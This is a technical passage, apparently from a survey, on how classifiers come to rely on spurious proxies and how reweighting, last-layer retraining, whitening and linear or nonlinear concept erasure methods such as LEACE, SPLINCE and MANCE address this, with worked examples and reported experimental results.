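Another remedy is a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m for positive margins m. With this loss, a weight of 10 puts the boundary in the one-input example at −0.52 however large θ becomes, because the weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it by a constant. Logit adjustment, a related method, requires larger margins for small groups. Dividing the scores by different constants for different groups changes the final solution, but adding constants changes only the path towards it because, like ln w, they become negligible as the scores grow.

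A more radical option is to change what the model learns to predict. Li and colleagues trained generative classifiers, which model how the images of each class look and then choose the class that makes a new image most likely. A model cannot meet this objective by learning only the background, because it must also account for the animal. The generative classifiers reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for standard training. The gain on CelebA was smaller, from 50.5% to 69.4%. However, the generative classifiers also used a different type of network from the baselines, none of which had balanced the label and the proxy jointly.

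### Large features and easy features

In the last row of the table above, the model classifies cows on snow correctly even though the data is neither balanced nor weighted. The only change is that the ground values are smaller.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain this preference for large features. Among the classifiers that separate the training data with margins of at least 1, the max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared parameters. This sum can be written as

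v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …,

where λₖ is the variance of the representation along its k-th principal direction and vₖ is how much the score varies along that direction. A direction with nine times the variance can therefore make the same contribution at a ninth of the cost. An L2 penalty has the same bias, so it can restore the influence of the weights and still favour the background.

A network can also rely on a feature because it is simpler. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the network trains on new examples at every step, so memorisation is not involved, yet the shortcut still dominates. The weights for XOR and for the shortcut both grow geometrically at first, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. Once the network classifies the typical examples with a large margin γ, the gradient that would strengthen the XOR feature shrinks in proportion to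 e^(−γ).

The exceptions push in the other direction. If they make up a fixed share λ of the data, the shortcut stops growing when the two forces balance, at

γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

With 5% exceptions, this is 2.9, the natural log of the 19 to 1 odds that the shortcut is right in training. In a simplified version with one neuron, the XOR feature then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of exceptions. This rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the intended feature takes about three times as long to catch up in the second case.

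In the simulations where the network eventually learned XOR, separate groups of neurons represented XOR and the shortcut, so the network could classify both typical examples and exceptions correctly.

The shortcut's initial growth is proportional to ½ − λ. Balancing this data from the start would therefore remove its head start.

### When imbalance helps

Balance can also have the opposite effect. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer. At a share of 0.50, the shortcut is uninformative, as it would be in a jointly balanced dataset.

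A run counted as successful if, in at least one of the checks made every 100 epochs, it correctly classified all 2,048 test examples in which the shortcut was wrong. The table gives the number of successes out of 30 runs. An attention head is a component that selects which parts of the sequence to combine.

| Share where the shortcut is right | One layer, one head | One layer, two heads | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
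|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 23 |

The largest network never succeeded on balanced data but succeeded in 77% of runs at a share of 0.90. Chou and Hoang attribute this to the shortcut becoming saturated. The network quickly learns to classify the 90% of examples that are typical with near-zero loss, so they supply very little gradient, and most of it then comes from the exceptions, which the network keeps getting wrong. By the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was on average 17 times as large as that from the typical examples. In the two-layer network, this seems to make the attention heads stop selecting the largest number and start encoding whether numbers are odd or even. One-layer networks mostly stayed with the shortcut.

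This looks like the reverse of Li and colleagues' account, in which the network memorises the exceptions once the typical examples stop supplying gradient. Which outcome occurs probably depends on whether the general rule is easier to learn than the exceptions are to memorise.

The networks that failed on balanced data did so for a different reason. They had not learned to add up the sequence, so their low accuracy is not evidence that they relied on the proxy. Their heads never developed a strong preference for the largest number. A measure of how closely attention followed the size of the numbers peaked at 0.30, compared with 0.98 at a share of 0.90.

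A three-class version of the task supports the idea that informative shortcuts helped. The label was the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder when the first number was divided by 3. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, and in 90% when it was right 50% of the time. They succeeded in no runs when it was right 33% of the time, the rate at which it is uninformative.

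There are good reasons not to unbalance a real dataset on this evidence. When Chou and Hoang used numbers from 0 to 10, the largest network succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data. When the shortcut in the three-class task was based on the largest number, a one-layer network did better than every two-layer one. With stronger weight decay (a pull towards smaller parameters), 21 of 30 runs succeeded at a share of 0.90, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut. Someone without test examples that contradict the shortcut would not know when to stop training. The experiments varied only the mixture of examples, and did not test balancing weights or group DRO.

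### Retraining the last layer

Discarding photographs works better when only a small part of the network has to learn from those that remain. Last-layer retraining first trains the whole network as usual on the original data, then replaces the final layer and trains only the new layer on photographs the network has not seen. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), these held-out photographs are jointly balanced. The method assumes that the network has learned to represent both the animal and the ground, and that the original last layer gives the ground too much weight.

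Earlier work had found that retraining a network's last layer on held-out data could raise worst-group accuracy even when those data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the training examples of each class converge on a single point in the representation. Those points would mostly reflect typical examples, whereas held-out examples would stay spread out and might lead to a better max-margin classifier.

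The evidence did not support this. Neural collapse had not occurred after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the retrained layer had not reached the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. The second result is also a reason to be careful about applying the limiting theory to ordinary training runs.

Hill and colleagues then varied the balance of the training and held-out data separately. They set the rare groups to between 5% and 100% of the size of the common ones and kept the amount of data in each stage fixed. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the proxy is mentions of demographic groups. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the proxy is negation words.

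Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when the held-out data were less balanced. A retrained network performed much like one trained from the start on data with the same balance as the held-out set. The correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ordinary and retrained networks averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI.

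This also explains the earlier results. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from a validation set that was better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were trained on data that repeated examples from the smaller class, which lowered their worst-group accuracy and left more room for improvement.

The same paper has evidence that how the data is balanced matters. When the whole network was trained on jointly balanced data, repeating or upweighting rare examples made worst-group accuracy fall sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, as did upweighting on MultiNLI. Discarding common examples did not cause a similar collapse. On CelebA, DFR also worked better with discarding than with either alternative. We would expect these results if networks can fit the rare examples individually, but the experiments do not isolate that cause.

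Retraining requires recording the proxy only for the held-out photographs, which is a practical advantage. But it can't add a feature that the original network never learned. Hill and colleagues leave open how networks come to learn both the intended feature and the proxy.

### Whitening

Whitening transforms a representation so that every direction has variance 1 and all the coordinates are uncorrelated. It needs no record of the proxy, but it leaves the label and the proxy as correlated as before and normally preserves all the information in the representation. If a probe could recover the proxy before whitening, an equally flexible probe can recover it afterwards. Whitening helps by removing a max-margin classifier's bias toward high-variance directions.

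Holstege and colleagues tested this on representations from networks they had already trained on each dataset. They fitted a linear classifier with an L2 penalty, balancing the classes but not the proxy. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing. It also brought a significant improvement on CelebA but no significant change on MultiNLI. The image results are averages over ten training runs.

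Standardisation, which gives each coordinate a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between them, did 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds and about 10 points worse than doing nothing. Yet it also made the classifier rely less on directions with large variance, so a preference for those directions can't fully explain the results.

Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference to it on the other two datasets. Holstege and colleagues suggest that DFR had already reduced the preference for large-variance directions on those two.

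A theorem in the paper shows how much the proxy can still contribute to the score after whitening, for data with one intended feature, one proxy and more noise coordinates than training examples. In the paper's simulation, the proxy agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the intended feature. Both have little noise (variance 0.01, before the proxy is scaled up). For these settings, the theorem gives contributions of 0.97 from the intended feature and 0.02 from the proxy. If the noise variance were 1, the contributions would be 0.40 and 0.24. The proxy would then be a useful second source of information about the label, and whitening does not remove the incentive to use it.

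Whitening can also amplify noise. When the number of noise coordinates is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variance, and scaling them up lets the classifier memorise the data in new ways. Holstege and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening. The intended feature may also be the one with the largest variance, in which case whitening removes a helpful bias towards that feature.

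## What linear concept erasure guarantees

Unlike whitening, concept erasure deliberately removes information about the proxy. Some erasure methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it covers less than people have sometimes assumed.

We can illustrate what each method does with the opening collection of 1,000 photographs, in which 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground. The representation of each photograph is two numbers, R = (s, g). The shape s is +1 for a cow and −1 for a penguin, and the ground g is +1 for grass and −1 for snow. The correlation between s and g is 0.9.

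### Subtracting one direction at a time

The simplest kind of erasure chooses a vector u of length 1 and subtracts the part of R that lies along it:

R′ = R − (u·R)u.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender directions from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. They found these directions from the differences between gendered pairs such as "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that two debiasing methods had mostly hidden the gender bias. Supposedly neutral words still clustered by gender, so the bias could be recovered from the distances between them.

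Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which learns the directions from data:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from R.
2. Subtract the part of R that lies along the classifier's weight vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common value of Z.

In the example, the first classifier uses g alone, and subtracting its direction leaves (s, 0). But s still predicts the ground for 95% of the photographs, because cows usually stand on grass. So the next round removes s as well, which leaves nothing for recognising the animal.

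Ten rounds of INLP on word embeddings reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a word's gender association to 54.4%. Subtracting ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests after 35 rounds of INLP. A measure of how well two automatically found clusters matched the gender groups fell from 100% to 0.31%. But a word's neighbours still carried a lot of information about its gender bias. The correlation between a profession's original gender bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

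A simpler method, mean projection, removes the direction that joins the two groups' average representations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### How LEACE works

INLP uses one direction for two purposes: to measure the proxy and to subtract it. LEACE uses different directions for the two. In the example, the best linear measure of the ground is g, but the grass and snow photographs differ on average in both coordinates. Their means are (0.9, 1) and (−0.9, −1). LEACE measures g and subtracts it along (0.9, 1):

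R′ = (s, g) − g(0.9, 1) = (s − 0.9g, 0).

| Photograph | Number | Original R | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Cow on snow | 25 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.9, 0) |
| Penguin on grass | 25 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.9, 0) |
| Penguin on snow | 475 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |

After LEACE, the average on grass is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0, and the average on snow is also zero.

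The general formula is

r(R) = R − W⁺PW(R − E[R]).

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of R. W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ, where Σ contains the covariances between the coordinates of R and Z. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of R and whiten the result.
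2. Keep only the part that lies in the directions that covary with Z. A yes-or-no proxy has one such direction.
3. Return this part to the original coordinates.
4. Subtract it from R.

After whitening, one projection is enough to remove all linear information about Z, because when every direction has the same variance, the best linear predictor of Z points in the same direction as the difference between the group means. In the example's original coordinates, the predictor points along (0, 1) and the difference between the means points along (0.9, 1).

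Mean projection also makes the group means equal, but it changes R slightly more than LEACE does, with a mean squared distance of 1.90 compared with 1.81. In a four-point example in *LEACE*, mean projection makes twice as large a change as LEACE does.

LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier still did better than guessing the most common category.

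### Rounds of erasure do not count dimensions

Because INLP needed so many rounds, *Null It Out* described gender as spanning "dozens to hundreds" of directions. Later researchers have also used the number of rounds to measure how widely a concept is spread across a model's representation. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number depends on the coordinates used for the representation.

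Suppose the representation is (s − 0.9g, g) instead of (s, g). It contains the same information, because adding 0.9g to the first coordinate recovers s. But INLP now needs one round instead of two, because removing g leaves a coordinate that has zero covariance with the ground.

Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for normal variables. Let S and N be independent standard normals, let Z be the sign of S, and let R = (S + aN, N). For every a, one linear combination of R's coordinates contains all the information about Z, and a rank-one edit can make R independent of Z. Yet erasure with least-squares classifiers takes one round if a = 0 and two rounds otherwise.

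In practice, a small a may make no difference. After the first round, the best linear predictor explains 13% of the variance in Z when a = 1 but only 0.6% when a = 0.1, and an ordinary stopping rule could easily miss that 0.6%.

They also ran a version in which each round predicts two numbers, the sine and cosine of an angle, and removes up to two directions from a four-dimensional representation. With 4,000 examples and a = 0, erasure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With a = 1, it took 5.75 rounds on average, even with a cap of eight. Counting two dimensions per round would give 11.5 dimensions, more than the four in the representation.

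Measuring angles and lengths relative to the covariance of the original representation gives the same count in all linear coordinates, provided the classifier's penalty also changes to match. Jin and colleagues stress that this choice is still a convention. A long run of INLP is therefore weak evidence that a concept has many dimensions.

### Why equal means defeat every linear predictor

For a yes-or-no proxy, three statements are equivalent, provided that both values of Z occur and R has a finite mean:

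1. The two groups have the same average representation, E[R | Z = 0] = E[R | Z = 1].
2. Every coordinate of R has zero covariance with Z.
3. For every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because, by the earlier formula, each covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the group averages.

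To get from 1 to 3, take any linear predictor η = b + w·R and any loss L(η, z) that is convex in η. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within each group, therefore,

E[L(η, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[η | Z = z], z).

Because η is linear, its average in group z is b + w·E[R | Z = z]. The group means of R are equal, so this is the same number c in both groups. Averaging over the groups gives

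E[L(η, Z)] ≥ E[L(c, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction c, so η can't do better than the best constant. For squared error, the difference between the two sides is the variance of η within the groups, so any use of R only adds noise.

Log loss is enough to show that 3 implies 2. The best constant prediction is p, the probability that Z = 1. Starting from that constant, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights w is E[(p − Z)R], which equals −Cov(R, Z). If any covariance were nonzero, a small step in the weights would reduce the loss below that of the best constant.

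*LEACE* proves the equivalence for proxies with any number of categories. If Z is continuous, the guarantee covers only squared error.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Accuracy is not a convex loss. In the example, the rule "grass if s − 0.9g is positive" is right for 95% of the photographs after LEACE, yet no linear predictor beats a constant on squared error or log loss. This is because the few exceptions have values 19 times as large as the typical photographs and carry a correspondingly large penalty. He and colleagues point out a similar gap for AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks examples. Equal group means don't force AUROC to chance level for every linear score.

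The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear predictors. The four values in the LEACE column are all different, so a lookup table would identify the ground every time. In the word-embedding experiment, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

The guarantee also weakens on new data, because the group means are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose R has 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates and Z records whether the first is positive, a case that Jin and colleagues also simulate. If the mean difference is estimated from 1,000 photographs and that direction is erased, a linear classifier trained on plenty of new photographs could still predict Z correctly about 79% of the time, because sampling noise in the other 1,023 coordinates pulls the estimated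 direction away from the true one. Accuracy falls to 62% when the eraser is fitted on 10,000 photographs and to 54% with 100,000.

Testing a probe on the data used to fit the eraser would hide this problem. He and colleagues note that a logistic probe fitted optimally to that data must output a constant, so exactly chance performance only confirms what the mathematics already guarantees.

More data does not help if the mixture of photographs changes. In a collection with 250 photographs of each kind, s − 0.9g averages −0.9 on grass and +0.9 on snow, so a linear predictor can again predict the ground better than a constant can.

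Finally, the guarantee does not cover the behavior of a model trained on the erased representation, which can still rely on the proxy. The example contradicts the argument in *Null It Out* that a last layer trained only on linearly guarded vectors cannot take the proxy into account. Before erasure, least squares would predict the animal from s alone and ignore the ground. After LEACE, the best it can do is s − 0.9g, which gives 0.1 for a cow on grass and 1.9 for the same cow on snow. Erasure has made the model rely on the ground, in the opposite direction from the usual shortcut. All four kinds of photograph are still on the correct side of zero, but a little noise would cause errors mostly on the typical ones.

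An experiment in *LEACE* shows how retraining can undo some of the benefit of erasure. A classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their short biographies, with gender as the proxy. The bias measure was the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession, combined over all professions.

| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap |
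|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE and refitting the classifier | 78.1 | 0.158 |

Refitting recovered less than half of the lost accuracy and reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The refitted classifier was still somewhat less biased than the original.

### What a later classifier can reveal

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) ask whether the decisions of a classifier trained on erased data can reveal the proxy. They consider log-linear models, such as logistic regression, which turn linear scores (logits) into probabilities.

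When the proxy Z and the later decision are both binary, the decision provably reveals no more about Z than a linear predictor could already extract from the representation R. The proof assumes predictors that threshold a linear score and then output one of two fixed probabilities. The decision is also a threshold on a linear score. Any guess about Z based on the decision must follow it, reverse it or ignore it, so the guess is also a threshold rule or a constant. Therefore, if threshold rules can extract less than ε of information about Z from R, the decision also reveals less than ε.

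Equal means are not enough to satisfy this assumption. In the earlier example, where R has variance 1 on grass and 4 on snow, the decision rule "R is above 1.36" holds for about 9% of the grass photographs and 25% of the snow photographs.

Another result in the paper is stated in terms of accuracy. Suppose Z is evenly split and no linear classifier can predict it with accuracy above ½ + ε. Then, for any later binary linear classifier, the differences between the groups in how often it gives each answer add up to at most 4ε. The two-variance example reaches this limit. Its best linear cut-off is right 58% of the time, so ε is 0.08, and the frequency of each answer differs by 0.16 between the groups, for a total of 0.32.

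Even the binary theorem's stronger assumption is not enough when there are three or more classes. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits R, −R and 1.36, and chooses the class with the largest logit.

| Chosen class | When | Share of grass photographs (%) | Share of snow photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | R is above 1.36 | 9 | 25 |
| Second | R is below −1.36 | 9 | 25 |
| Third | Otherwise | 83 | 50 |

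Each logit is linear in R and has the same average on grass as on snow. But choosing the largest logit is nonlinear, and the classifier picks the third class exactly when |R| is below 1.36. Its choice therefore predicts the ground as well as the earlier cut-off rule, which was right 66% of the time.

A model can also recover Z completely. Ravfogel and colleagues describe four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, where the quadrant determines Z but no linear model can predict Z. A four-class model can identify the quadrant, which reveals Z. They prove more generally that if linear boundaries divide the space into K regions, each containing only one value of Z, a K-class model can recover almost all the information about Z. The four LEACE values in the cow and penguin example fit this pattern, so a four-class model could identify the ground from them perfectly.

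They tested the theory on the same kind of biographies, using a different linear eraser called RLACE. After erasure, linear models predicted gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than guessing the more common gender. For 15 pairs of professions, they trained ordinary two-class profession classifiers, whose decisions revealed little about gender. Two-class models trained to reveal gender did so somewhat more, because the erasure did not generalise perfectly to new biographies. With four to eight classes, such models recovered gender almost completely.

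Those multiclass models were trained to find whatever labels best revealed gender, not to predict professions. The experiment therefore shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. A deployed classifier with 28 professions could still leak gender in this way, and testing R with a linear probe would not detect it.

### Keeping the covariance with the label

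Erasing the proxy can also remove much of what a linear classifier needs for its task. In the cow and penguin example, LEACE reduces the covariance between the first coordinate and the shape from 1 to 0.19. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce SPLINCE, which preserves this covariance. It finds the matrix M that changes R least in mean squared distance while satisfying two conditions:

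M Cov(R, Z) = 0 and M Cov(R, Y) = Cov(R, Y).

For data with mean zero, the solution is

M = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

W is the same whitening matrix as in LEACE. The columns of U span the whitened directions that do not covary with Z. The columns of V span the whitened direction that covaries with Y, together with every direction orthogonal to the whitened covariances with Y and Z. This works only if those two covariances do not point in the same direction.

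For the photographs, SPLINCE gives

R′ = (5.26, 4.74) × (s − 0.9g).

This restores the original covariances with the animal, 1 and 0.9, by stretching the data. A cow on snow moves from (1, −1) to (10, 9). The stretched data still contain only the single quantity that LEACE leaves, s − 0.9g. A linear classifier trained from scratch can rescale that quantity by any factor, so it can produce the same predictions from either representation.

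Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that erasers that remove the same directions, such as LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection, lead to identical predictions when someone retrains a linear model without a penalty, provided its loss has a unique minimum. This is because the erased representations are invertible linear transformations of one another. So none of these methods alone can give the retrained model back the shape s.

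The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE matters if the classifier has a penalty on its weights. To output s − 0.9g, a classifier needs a sum of squared weights of 1 after LEACE but only 0.02 after SPLINCE, so the penalty suppresses the prediction much less after SPLINCE. In experiments that used an L2 penalty to classify biographies and toxic comments in three languages, SPLINCE did better than LEACE when the label and the proxy were strongly correlated in the training data but not in the test data.

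The choice of erasure method also matters if nobody retrains the later layers. In *LEACE*, erasing part-of-speech information before every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection with the same linear guarantee, raised the loss to 3.24. Erasing random directions had no effect, so the damage depended on both the concept and the erasure method.

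Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on sentences about professions without retraining the language models. They wanted to erase stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how many times larger the odds of "he" over "she" became when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rose by one unit. A value of 1 means no effect.

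| Method | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: factual | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype effect, and SPLINCE kept the most factual information. But preserving a covariance did not keep the model's behaviour the same, since the factual effect rose by more than half in Llama 2 7B and fell by more than a quarter in Llama 3 8B. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and they report that SPLINCE sometimes fails on a model's middle layers.

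## Erasing nonlinear information and what it costs

A nonlinear probe can often recover a concept after linear erasure. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much it recovers from the middle layers of 13 language models. They erased three concepts: gender from short biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each of the 39 model-concept pairs also had a control that erasure was supposed to leave intact. For gender, this was the person's profession.

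The table gives the results when erasure was allowed to lower control accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. "At chance" means leakage was within half a percentage point of zero.

| Method | What it targets | Mean leakage (points) | Settings within the limit | Settings at chance |
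|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Group means | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| LEACE, then a covariance projection | Also the largest differences in variance | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | HSIC | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | Whatever a nonlinear probe finds | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | The two steps in the second row, then MANCE | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

Reducing group differences in covariance as well as in means halves the leakage. The covariance projection deletes only the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most, so some of the remaining 8.9 points may come from the covariance differences that are left.

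Leakage also varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy. After LEACE and the covariance projection, a probe's accuracy on it was 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for a constant guess. The same two steps left 14.8 points of leakage for gender and 11.5 for safety. If sycophancy contributed almost nothing to LEACE's average of 18.6 points, the other two concepts must have averaged about 28.

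### How to read the averages

For each setting, Avitan and colleagues fitted the eraser on 7,200 examples and tested it on another 2,400. Iterative methods produce a new version of the representation at every step. The researchers reported the version with leakage closest to zero among those that stayed within the limit on the control. If no version stayed within the limit, they excluded the setting from the average.

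Averaging leakage only over the settings where a method met the limit can make the method look better than it is. One variant of MANCE had a mean leakage of 5.7 points when the control could fall by 1 point, and 9.8 when it could fall by 3. A looser limit cannot make erasure harder in any one setting. The mean rose because the variant met the looser limit in 30 settings instead of 20, and the extra ten were harder. MANCE++ is missing two settings in the table. If each had 20 points of leakage, its average would be 1.0 instead of 0.0.

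The paper gives inconsistent results for Obliviator. In one table, it stays within the 3-point limit in all 39 settings, with a mean leakage of 4.0. In another, it stays within the limit in only 13 settings, with no leakage in any of them. Either way, Obliviator reached chance in 13 settings, while MANCE++ reached it in 32.

Avitan and colleagues also seem to have chosen each method's best step on the same test examples they used to report its leakage. Accuracy measured on 2,400 examples has a standard error of about 1 point. MANCE runs for 60 rounds, so it has many chances to reach near-zero leakage by luck, whereas LEACE has only one.

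### Adversaries and feature spaces

Adversarial training is an older approach. One network is trained to predict Z from the edited representation R′, while the encoder that produces R′ is trained to make those predictions fail. Akbari and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Elazar and Goldberg, describe the training as difficult and the erasure as often incomplete. The encoder is trained against only that one network, so a new classifier may still predict Z from R′.

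Kernelized linear erasure instead replaces R with nonlinear features φ(R) and linearly erases Z from them. No linear predictor can then recover Z from the edited features, but a predictor that applies another nonlinear function to them may still do so.

In the earlier brightness example, the variance is 1 on grass and 4 on snow. Let φ(R) = (R, R²). The two features are uncorrelated, and only R² has a different mean in the two groups, so LEACE replaces R² with a constant and leaves R unchanged. Each feature now has the same mean in both groups, so linear erasure in this feature space has succeeded. But squaring R recovers R², and guessing "grass" when |R| is below 1.36 is still right 66% of the time.

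Erasure using a kernel with infinitely many features still does not guarantee independence. Akbari and colleagues note that it would do so only if the features were approximately normal.

### Minimising HSIC

Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, measures dependence on the final R′ instead. If HSIC with characteristic kernels reaches zero, no later transformation can recover Z. Each round has two steps:

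1. Train a small network whose output R′ has a low HSIC with Z and a high HSIC with the original representation, with the previous round's output and, if labels are available, with Y.
2. Look for smooth functions of R′ that have no covariance with functions of Z, and keep those that covary most with the things worth preserving. Their values become the input to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues use many rounds because the goals conflict, and they expect a single optimisation to find a poor compromise. On unmodified BERT representations, the best earlier methods left gender or race predictable at 8 to 12 points above chance, while Obliviator brought this close to chance. Obliviator did less well in Avitan and colleagues' tests, as the table shows. Its output can also have a different number of dimensions from R, and then it can't be put back into the original model.

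HSIC depends on the scale of R′, but the information R′ carries does not. If we divide every brightness value by 10 and use a cut-off of 0.136, the rule is still right 66% of the time, but the squared MMD with the same Gaussian kernel falls from 0.094 to 0.0006. An encoder could therefore lower its HSIC by shrinking R′ instead of removing information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) prevents this by rescaling each vector to length 1 before computing HSIC. The paper also uses the effect of scale to prove that HSIC does not determine how much information R′ keeps about R, so a high HSIC does not reliably show that useful content has survived.

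### Matching distributions with a projection

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) allows only orthogonal projections. Its method, LEOPARD, keeps the r dimensions of the representation that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups, and discards the rest. An orthogonal projection cannot shrink the dimensions it keeps, and r is easy to adjust.

They tested it on BERT representations of biographies, from which a classifier could originally predict gender 99.4% of the time and profession 80.0% of the time. With 150 of the 768 dimensions left, gender accuracy was 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the same gender, and profession accuracy was 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, both accuracies were 54.1%.

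These results come from running LEACE before LEOPARD. Without LEACE, LEOPARD had trouble removing strong linear signals, and gender accuracy was still 58.8% with only ten dimensions left.

A projection can delete a direction but can't reshape the data along it. In the brightness example, LEOPARD would have to discard brightness entirely, although halving the snow values would make the two distributions identical. This restriction mattered in a test on erasing race, inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets. With 15 dimensions left, a probe still identified race 57.2% of the time, against 50% by chance, and accuracy on the tweets' sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, left less information about race (53.7%) and more about sentiment (73.9%). On the biographies, however, they lost more information about profession than LEOPARD did with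 150 dimensions.

### Small edits that follow the data

MANCE moves each representation separately, in a series of small steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe to predict Z and compute its gradient at the current point. This is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest unedited representations and the directions in which they vary most.
3. Project the gradient onto those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
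4. Subtract some of the point's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds because removing the most obvious signal can expose another. Steps 2 and 3 are based on the idea that real inputs produce representations in a thin, curved region of the space. Avitan and colleagues expect edits that stay inside this region to damage other concepts less.

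To test this, they ran MANCE++ without the projection in step 3, the variant that had 9.8 points of leakage and met the 3-point limit in only 30 settings. The comparison supports the idea but does not isolate the projection's effect, because the variant also used one step size for every point instead of adapting it to each point's neighbours.

MANCE took about eight minutes for one setting, compared with four seconds for LEACE. It also needs the stored neighbours every time it edits a new input.

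Erasure was harder when the controls were more correlated with the target. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes from CLIP's representations of CelebA photographs. When the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, MANCE++ stayed within the 3-point limit for all 40 targets and Obliviator for 29. With the five most correlated attributes, these counts fell to 34 and 15.

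### The price of full independence

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If R′ is independent of Z, then

I(R′; Y) ≤ I(R′; Y, Z) = I(R′; Z) + I(R′; Y | Z) = I(R′; Y | Z) ≤ H(Y | Z).

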